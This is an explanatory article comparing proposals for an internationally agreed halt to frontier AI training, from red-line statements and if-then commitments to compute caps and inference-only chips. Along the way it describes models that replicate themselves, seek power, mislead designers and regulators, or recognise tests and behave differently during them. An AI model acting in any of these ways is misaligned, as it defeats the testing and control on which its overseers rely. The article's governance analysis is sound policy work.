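# Capability triggers proposed for an international halt to frontier AI training

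## What a halt trigger is and which texts propose one

A halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that would start an internationally agreed stop to training more powerful frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a small number of companies produce them in very large computing runs. Scientists, campaigners and governments have been discussing halt triggers since 2023. Candidates include an AI system that copies itself to other computers without permission and one that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon.

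Many of the proposals use the term "red line" for something an AI system must never do or be able to do. A red line is a halt trigger only if the proposal also requires training to stop once a system crosses it, and most red-line proposals don't include that requirement.

### Where a stop could fall

Developers build a frontier model in stages. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and train it on text and other data using tens of thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts the next fragment of text, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After weeks or months, the network can write prose and computer code and answer questions on most subjects. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions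 and solve problems, mostly by giving it examples and rewarding successful attempts. Engineers save copies (checkpoints) along the way, and staff or outside evaluators test them for dangerous abilities. The company often uses the model internally before selling access over the internet or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

A stop could come before, during or after a training run. Before the run, there is no model to test, so a regulator can only examine the plan, especially how much computation the developer intends to use. During the run, testers can examine checkpoints and call a stop based on what they find. A stop between training and release is better called a release limit, because the finished model stays on the company's servers, where staff can still use it, including to build the next one. Once the developer has published the weights, a stop would achieve little because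 anyone may have a copy.

Test results have so far tended to affect how companies release models. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, reports that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released the models anyway with heightened safeguards.

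Testers can find a capability only in a model that already exists, at least as a checkpoint. A halt triggered by a capability would therefore hold back that model's successors, and somebody would still have to decide what to do with the model itself.

### Four kinds of condition

Most proposals base the trigger on a capability, meaning something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. An example is the ability to carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help. Testers can check for this ability by giving the model the task in a closed environment and seeing whether it succeeds.

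A propensity is what a system tends to do. If a model given an ordinary office task tried to obtain far more access and influence than the task needed, that would be evidence of power seeking, even if the attempt were clumsy and failed. Propensities are harder to test for, because a model that recognises a test may behave well during it. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report noted that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

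The easiest condition to write down is an amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement under which states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can apply such a limit before a run starts, without relying on any test of the model. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and the amount needed for a given ability changes over time. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, experts at a London workshop in December 2025 raised the concern that better algorithms may deliver the same abilities with much less computation.

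A trigger could also be an event, such as a serious accident or attack involving an AI system. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect ask governments to prepare an international response to AI crises, "including appropriate shutdown mechanisms". An event is harder to dispute than a test score, but a halt triggered by one would come only after harm or a near miss.

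### The Beijing statement and its successors

Later proposals repeatedly refer to a list from a two-day meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together senior scientists from China and the West. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. On the second day, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

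The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five lines and described the list as non-exhaustive:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power seeking: no system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
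- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to execute, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

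The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, while the other lines mostly concern what it could do or enable a person to do. The other lines depend on the deception line, because testers cannot trust their other results if a model can reliably fool them. The replication line has a gap, because on a literal reading it would allow a company to have AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, as long as its staff approved and assisted each step.

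The scientists' enforcement proposals were fairly specific but did not use the word "halt". They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, to give officials "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its rules met a shared standard, as checked by an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines.

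This scheme is closer to licensing than to a tripwire, a trigger that leaves training unrestricted until a system crosses a set line. A developer that fails to make its case cannot proceed with its system, even if a rival with a better case can. The scheme does not require all states to stop when one system crosses a line.

The burden of proof could nonetheless turn out stricter than any trigger. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI site, asks whether developers can prove that systems built on large language models will stay within the lines, and answers that for many current systems "probably they cannot". A regulator who applied the Beijing wording strictly might then have to refuse most frontier systems before any of them had done anything alarming. The signatories did not say whether they wanted that.

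The scientists kept the same design when they met in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones, with loss of market access again the main penalty. It adds an international body to coordinate the national authorities, incident reporting and contingency plans. Ya-Qin Zhang, a participant and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had used the series' statements as a reference for policy. His remark appears in the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), so the claim comes from people involved in the project.

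At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, sixteen months after Beijing, the scientists produced the "Shanghai Consensus". *Special Edition*, a newsletter's recap of that month's World AI Conference, describes it as a call for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest campaign on the subject began on 22 September 2025, around the time of the UN General Assembly. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a governance non-profit, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with more than 200 prominent signatories, later rising to over 300. The signatories included former heads of state, Nobel laureates and people in the AI industry, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urged governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational,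 with robust enforcement mechanisms".

They did not say which lines. The organisers state that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific ones and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* contrasted this with the earlier, more specific statement, which many of the same people had signed. There is a reasonable case for the vagueness, because a petition with a fixed list would have lost everyone who objected to one item on it. But it also left a government willing to meet the deadline with no text to sign.

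What the campaign does offer is ten examples. Six concern uses of AI by people:

- command of nuclear weapons
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass surveillance
- impersonation of humans
- harm to children
- mass persuasion at a superhuman level

The other four examples concern the behaviour of the systems themselves. The organisers would prohibit the "deployment" of systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and the "uncontrolled release" of offensive cyber agents. The bans extend to development only for systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and for systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

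The clearest statement of a halt on the campaign's website is quoted from OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The promise covers only OpenAI's own models and involves no states or other firms.

The organisers later held workshops with diplomats and researchers. At the London session in December 2025, some of the 76 experts from 16 countries came close to proposing an actual halt trigger. The Future Society records the idea as "capability-based stop-gaps", thresholds that would automatically bring in stricter rules and could signal when there was good reason to slow or stop development. The thresholds were "yet to be defined", and the idea had notable support among participants but no consensus.

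### What governments have done with it

The campaign's rough plan for 2026 was for states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, for a UN dialogue in Geneva to produce a fuller list in July, and for a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement to open negotiations by December. At the summit in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations backed a declaration. Its security measures are voluntary and led by industry, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

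Governments came nearest to proposing a trigger on 21 September 2026, when 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting rather than a halt. The statement specified no thresholds and was not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

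Three days later the campaign's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, singled out a red line, which they had declined to do for a year. With AI Safety Connect, another non-profit, they asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, "until it can be done safely". The three groups complained that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on it. They wanted a common threshold with independent verification, and negotiations to begin at once.

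In November, nine governments, now including Britain and France, and nine companies met in Paris and signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers promise to be able to shut a model down even during training, but the declaration sets no condition for doing so. On 23 November, at a gathering in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that schedule, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. Older items on the campaign's list are also moving slowly. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, mentions a recent setback in the effort to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous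 weapons, which the UN has been discussing in some form since 2013.

### The texts compared

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Its 2025 Superintelligence Statement seeks a ban on AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Companies that signed commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024 each agreed to define risks they would treat as intolerable.

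| Date | Text | Author or signatories | Condition | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | None; immediate, for systems beyond GPT-4 | Six-month pause in training |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | IDAIS | Five red lines | Registration, proof from developers, market access at stake |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Risk thresholds that each company sets | That company does not develop or deploy the model |
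| September 2024 | Venice statement | IDAIS | Red lines such as Beijing's | Proof to national authorities, market access at stake |
| November 2024 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Existential Risk Observatory | AI judged too close to loss of control | States halt unsafe training |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | CeSIA and The Future Society | Red lines for governments to define | "Robust enforcement", unspecified |
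| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | Future of Life Institute | None; ban from the start | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| November 2025 | Draft agreement | MIRI | Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | States prohibit the run |
| September 2026 | Call for control | President of the Republic of Finland and 21 other leaders | Capability thresholds, unspecified | States convene |
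| September 2026 | Statement on self-improvement | CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect | Self-improvement past a threshold still to be set | Limits until it is safe |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Government of the Netherlands, eight other governments, nine companies | None | Developers able to shut models down |

Only four of the eleven texts would stop training across borders, and three of those have no trigger in the strict sense. The 2023 letter demanded an immediate pause. The Superintelligence Statement and the MIRI draft are default prohibitions, which apply from the first day and end only when a stated safety condition is met. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the only text under which training continues until a specified event occurs and states then halt together. The 2026 statement on self-improvement would also qualify if governments set the threshold and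 if "limit" meant "stop".

In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold and its promise binds only itself. Governments have signed two of the eleven texts, the September call and the Paris Declaration, and neither commits any state to halt training under any condition.

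## The case for halting when a named capability appears

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that companies can keep training models, and people can keep using the results, until a model shows the named capability. If none ever does, the agreement imposes little burden beyond the testing.

The idea began as a rule for individual companies, with a halt as the fallback. Researchers then proposed ways to stop several developers at once, and eventually several countries.

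### Agreeing on a danger that has not arrived

Experts disagree about when AI will become dangerous, and about whether it will at all. Supporters of a conditional pause don't have to settle that question first, as supporters of an immediate pause do. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) presents conditional commitments as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can sign because they expect strong safeguards to follow soon, and those who expect it in the distant future, or never, can sign because they expect to do little beyond running tests.

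Suppose a government thinks a given capability has a 5 percent chance of appearing this decade. If it agrees to halt training only when that capability appears, then by that estimate there is a 95 percent chance that it will pay only for tests this decade. An immediate pause would cost it the same whether or not the capability appeared.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) makes the same case for regulation. It calls for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues thought governments could adopt such rules despite disagreeing about the pace of AI.

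The argument may matter even more between rival states. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, doubts that the two governments will soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military use. But neither gains from losing control of a system that can replicate itself or help cause a biological catastrophe, so she would have them negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is holding back too. A capability trigger doesn't remove that problem. States could agree to one without much trust, but by the time a model reached the trigger, they would need both trust and reliable test results from each other's laboratories.

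### The if-then commitment

The basic form is a conditional promise called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay release or further development until those safeguards are ready.

In Karnofsky's example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has this capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this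 probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

A developer with good enough safeguards would therefore never have to stop. Bengio and colleagues asked companies for commitments of this kind until regulation was ready, but they wanted governments to go further and be prepared to halt the development and deployment of AI models "in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. They gave examples of dangerous capabilities, including self-replication and breaking into computer systems, but did not say what level of any of them should trigger a halt.

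Several companies had published capability thresholds by then, with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply a method. He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- The safeguards are difficult or slow to build. If they were cheap, developers could simply adopt them now.
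- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

Karnofsky's list has six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a novice, and raising a modest state programme to the level of top experts. Two concern cyberattacks: raising a modest state programme to the level of the leading intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky called the list a sketch and thought the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has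 a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

A halt needs a stronger justification than a requirement for safeguards does. If a company can make a capability safe by securing its weights and blocking certain requests, other countries have little reason to stop training. Automating AI research comes closest to justifying a halt. Karnofsky expects it could quickly produce many different risks, before anyone has built safeguards against them.

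### Coordinated Pausing

An if-then commitment binds only the company that makes it. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to extend the pause to its competitors:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have one, its developer pauses.
3. The other developers receive notice of the finding.
4. They pause too.
5. Developers analyse the capability.
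6. Work resumes.

The third and fourth steps change the incentives. A company that pauses alone loses its lead to competitors, so it has a good reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. If every company pauses, it loses less by being honest about what it finds. But competitors also learn from the notice that the capability is achievable, and a company that was behind may want to verify the claim before stopping its own work.

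Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, ranging from a voluntary arrangement to a legal duty. Under the voluntary version, any company that ignores the notice gains an advantage over those that respect it. A legal duty solves this problem within one country, but foreign competitors can continue unless their governments pass similar laws.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the existing proposals and outlined a treaty to bind governments. The treaty would cover private and public developers, and civilian and military models. They write that it would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

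A compute threshold serves as an "initial filter". Training runs above it would remain legal, which they would not under the MIRI draft agreement, but developers would have to submit the models to audits. The outline gives no number for the threshold. The treaty would leave AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, to set and revise it. Other proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

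The institutes, or other public bodies, would then test each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. Testers would get at least some access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its developer paused work on it.

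Scholefield and colleagues count risks from loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use, but they do not say how much risk is unacceptable. The institutes could ask developers to show that risks stay below a stated number, as the American nuclear regulator does with its goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. But Bengio and colleagues describe rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI as an open challenge, so it is unclear where a comparable number would come from. Barten, posting as Otto (2025), mentions in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that some large harms are outside the treaty's scope, including mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence.

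The treaty specifies who decides on a pause but not which capability would trigger one. An institute could therefore act on a danger that nobody listed in advance. But governments would sign without knowing what might force their companies to pause, and each could put pressure on its own institute. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

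The pause also applies only to the model that failed its audit, so a competitor could keep training until its own model failed. *Coordinated Pausing* would stop both at once. The standard of proof is unclear too. In one sentence the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next the pause follows if they determine that it does. An institute could easily be unable to reach either conclusion, and the wording leaves unclear whether a pause would then follow.

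### Dangers that tests miss

A capability trigger works only if someone notices that a model has met it. Bengio and colleagues, who favour such triggers, concede that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails a task in testing may succeed with slightly different instructions or better tools. Scholefield and colleagues add that nobody can foresee all the ways AI could cause harm, or all the capabilities involved.

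Defenders can reasonably answer the first problem by proposing harder tests. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the most difficult tests that are practical to run. For weapons, testers might check whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a real weapon. Righetti has proposed a controlled trial along these lines. If a model passes, Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because no practical test could settle the matter further. Simpler tests are still useful for clearing weak models, since a model that cannot answer basic biology questions is unlikely to guide an amateur through the full task.

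Harder tests do not address dangers that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky replies that the same safeguards often work against several threats. Secure storage for model weights, for example, would help against misuse that nobody predicted. This argument supports safeguards better than it supports a halt. A halt would hold back the next model and any unforeseen dangers it would bring, but it begins only when a listed capability appears, so an unlisted danger that came earlier would not trigger it.

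Karnofsky accepts that people who consider the risks huge and imminent will probably not find the framework cautious enough. I expect states that share that view to prefer a ban from the start.

### Capabilities that appear between tests

Developers do not choose every capability a model acquires. According to Bengio and colleagues, unforeseen capabilities appear as systems grow, and people often discover them only after release. A model can also improve after its last test, when engineers give it new tools or train it a little further.

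Testing during development, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, shortens the gap. The other remedy is to stop before the capability appears. Karnofsky calls this a buffer, where the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near. Wagman would have states watch for early indicators, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in computing. Specified work would slow or pause if the indicators showed danger approaching faster than safeguards.

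A buffer makes the halt safer but weakens the original case for it. The government that thought it had a 5 percent chance of having to halt must now halt whenever an indicator suggests danger, even if the danger would never have come. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants were divided on whether red lines for autonomous AI research would be effective, and one warned that setting lines too early could handicap beneficial development. A wide margin may still be justified if the harm is irreversible, but the wider it is, the more the tripwire resembles a ban from the start.

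### Moving the line

The people who set a line may also change their minds when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. Because nobody actually made it, this is weak evidence that states would break a real one, but it does suggest how easily a capability that sounds alarming in advance comes to seem ordinary once people have lived with it.

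Company policies provide better evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that one justification for the revision was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

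Defenders reply that this is to be expected when a company judges itself. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also suggested "escape clauses" for companies whose competitors ignored the rules. A treaty with outside testers would remove the company's conflict of interest, and if it bound every competitor, it would also remove the main excuse. A fixed line is crude, but it does not allow case-by-case exceptions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* quotes a former researcher at a frontier company who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

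Governments can still rewrite a treaty or leave it, and they may be most tempted to do so when the trigger is met, since that is when they would give up the most by halting. Karnofsky expects extreme pressure to race once AI can automate AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on its revised policy, has since become more sceptical of the idea of a line. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". His example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling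 evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, a "grey zone", and fears that a company pausing alone in it would seem to be crying wolf. He allows that this might change with broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same gap. Leaving aside the effect of Anthropic's safeguards, an institute might have ordered a pause in May 2025 if it had to be convinced of safety, but might still have been waiting in February 2026 if it had to establish danger. Like the Beijing scientists, Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, so doubt would be a reason to stop. They point out that safety is easier to show when a system's capabilities are limited, so the rule would become stricter in practice as models improved.

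## The case for prohibiting superintelligence by default

A capability trigger with a strict burden of proof is already close to a ban. Supporters of a default prohibition would make the ban explicit and require anyone who wants to lift it to show that building superintelligence is safe.

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, make the fullest case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and attach a draft treaty. They most fear a superintelligence with aims its developers did not intend, which they think could plausibly lead to human extinction. They add that a halt would reduce the risks of misuse, war and mass unemployment, so people who do not share their main fear could still support one.

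### Why a tripwire might come too late

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, and that once a model has one, halting training might not be enough. A trained model can do harm just by being run (inference), so states would have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successors. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than those on training. If the model could also do much of the work of AI research, it might find more efficient training methods, which would weaken any limit on hardware. Detecting the capability in a checkpoint would not prevent these problems, because a checkpoint is already a working model.

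Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. AI chips spread to more owners each year, and governments may start building secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't yet exist on a large scale. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new frontier model speeds up work on its successor, so a cheater should need less time for the last stretch towards a dangerous capability than for the stretch before it.

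Suppose developers need twelve months to get from 60 to 80 percent of the way to a dangerous capability, and six months for the rest. A developer that violates a halt would need eighteen months to reach the capability if states halted at 60 percent, but only six if they halted at 80 percent, which would give other states a third of the time to notice and respond. This assumes that the developer can use the best existing models, which is likely if companies are selling access to them.

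Scher and colleagues put a common expert estimate of extinction risk at around 10 percent. They argue that this is ample reason to halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a large share of respondents, but still a minority. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because reactor engineers can estimate risk from operating records and known faults, while the 10 percent figure is opinion about systems nobody has built.

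### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft begins with the United States and China, which would try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Its first article bans the development of superintelligence outright. Because nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, the working rules limit computation:

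- Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and use only training techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states prohibit training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
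- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, states prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP.

People could keep using existing models. They could also own a few AI chips, but clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to reach 10²⁴.

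The upper limit is below the scale at which companies were already training. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for a limit below current practice.

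The ban includes a capability trigger for the training runs it permits. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor these runs and could ask for checkpoints. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. This power is broader than the single-model pause in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Scher and colleagues do not define "worrisome". Their wording also seems to let the United States or China veto a pause order, since each may veto any decision of the technical body. Each country's inspectors can refuse permission before a run starts, so it would be easier to prevent a run than to stop one that either country wanted to finish. These gaps matter less than they would in a treaty built on tripwires alone, because the developer still has to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP if the technical body misses a warning sign.

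The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a developer could do with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and nobody would be monitoring a run that small unless the thresholds had been lowered. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress at that rate.

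States would therefore control or prohibit research into more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and better methods for training general-purpose systems. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The research limits may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce fairly. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but governments would have to interview them and rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to learn what they were working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they aren't excited about it.

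They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, sets out a gradual path to it. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This delay is risky by the draft's own reasoning, because limits on training alone may no longer be enough if models trained since November 2025 can already do a large share of AI research.

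### Choosing a compute line

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Unlike MIRI's draft, it would also prohibit the possession and use of systems above that threshold, so companies would have to withdraw many models already on the market. If the threefold yearly improvement is right, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 could be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023, so MIRI's limit is in effect looser even though the number is the same.

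The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two totals, one converted to 16-bit operations and one counting all operations in whatever format the developer used. Negotiators would have to agree on a counting method before a shared figure would be meaningful.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would let governments stop training above a limit. They mention that other proposals use 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, but do not adopt a number themselves. The thresholds of 10²¹ and 10²⁵ differ partly because they trigger different responses. Miotti's lower figure triggers regulation, 10²⁴ triggers a ban in both treaty drafts, and 10²⁵ usually triggers closer scrutiny.

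Al Ramiah and colleagues rejected capability tests as the main trigger because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of accidents and known faults, but advanced AI has no such record and may fail in unpredictable ways. An inspector can at least count computation objectively.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use tests to keep the computation limit up to date. If a model matched the previous best results with less computation, regulators would lower the limit. The tests would measure broad ability, so nobody would have to guess which capability would be dangerous. The proposal leaves open which tests to use and calls for a wide safety margin until testing improves. MIRI's technical body would also test models to adjust its thresholds. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly if anyone could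 confidently predict them before training.

The compute proposals also need capability tests, but they depend less on the results. A misleading result might leave the compute limit somewhat too high, and a safety margin could offset part of the error. Under a tripwire, the same result could prevent a halt from starting.

A limit on training compute does not stop developers from improving a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues see early signs of a shift in this direction and warn that their agreement would work less well the longer states waited to adopt it.

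### Stopping the chips

An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposes a "hardwired pause", which avoids the need to choose a FLOP threshold. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explains that factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. Manufacturers would build an approved model's weights into the circuits of some of these chips. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived.

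They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They are confident because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German supplier, Zeiss, for their mirrors. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimated that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A country that wanted to go well beyond Astra in secret would have to disguise the use of at least that many chips for months.

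The design deals with one of the main worries about a tripwire, that a model already good at AI research could train its successor. Inference-only chips could not train a new model, whether a person or another AI system gave the instructions. But existing training chips remain a danger until states have found and registered nearly all of them, and Fithian says the verification tools are still in development. In the English version of the article, published by Mint, the three also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervened.

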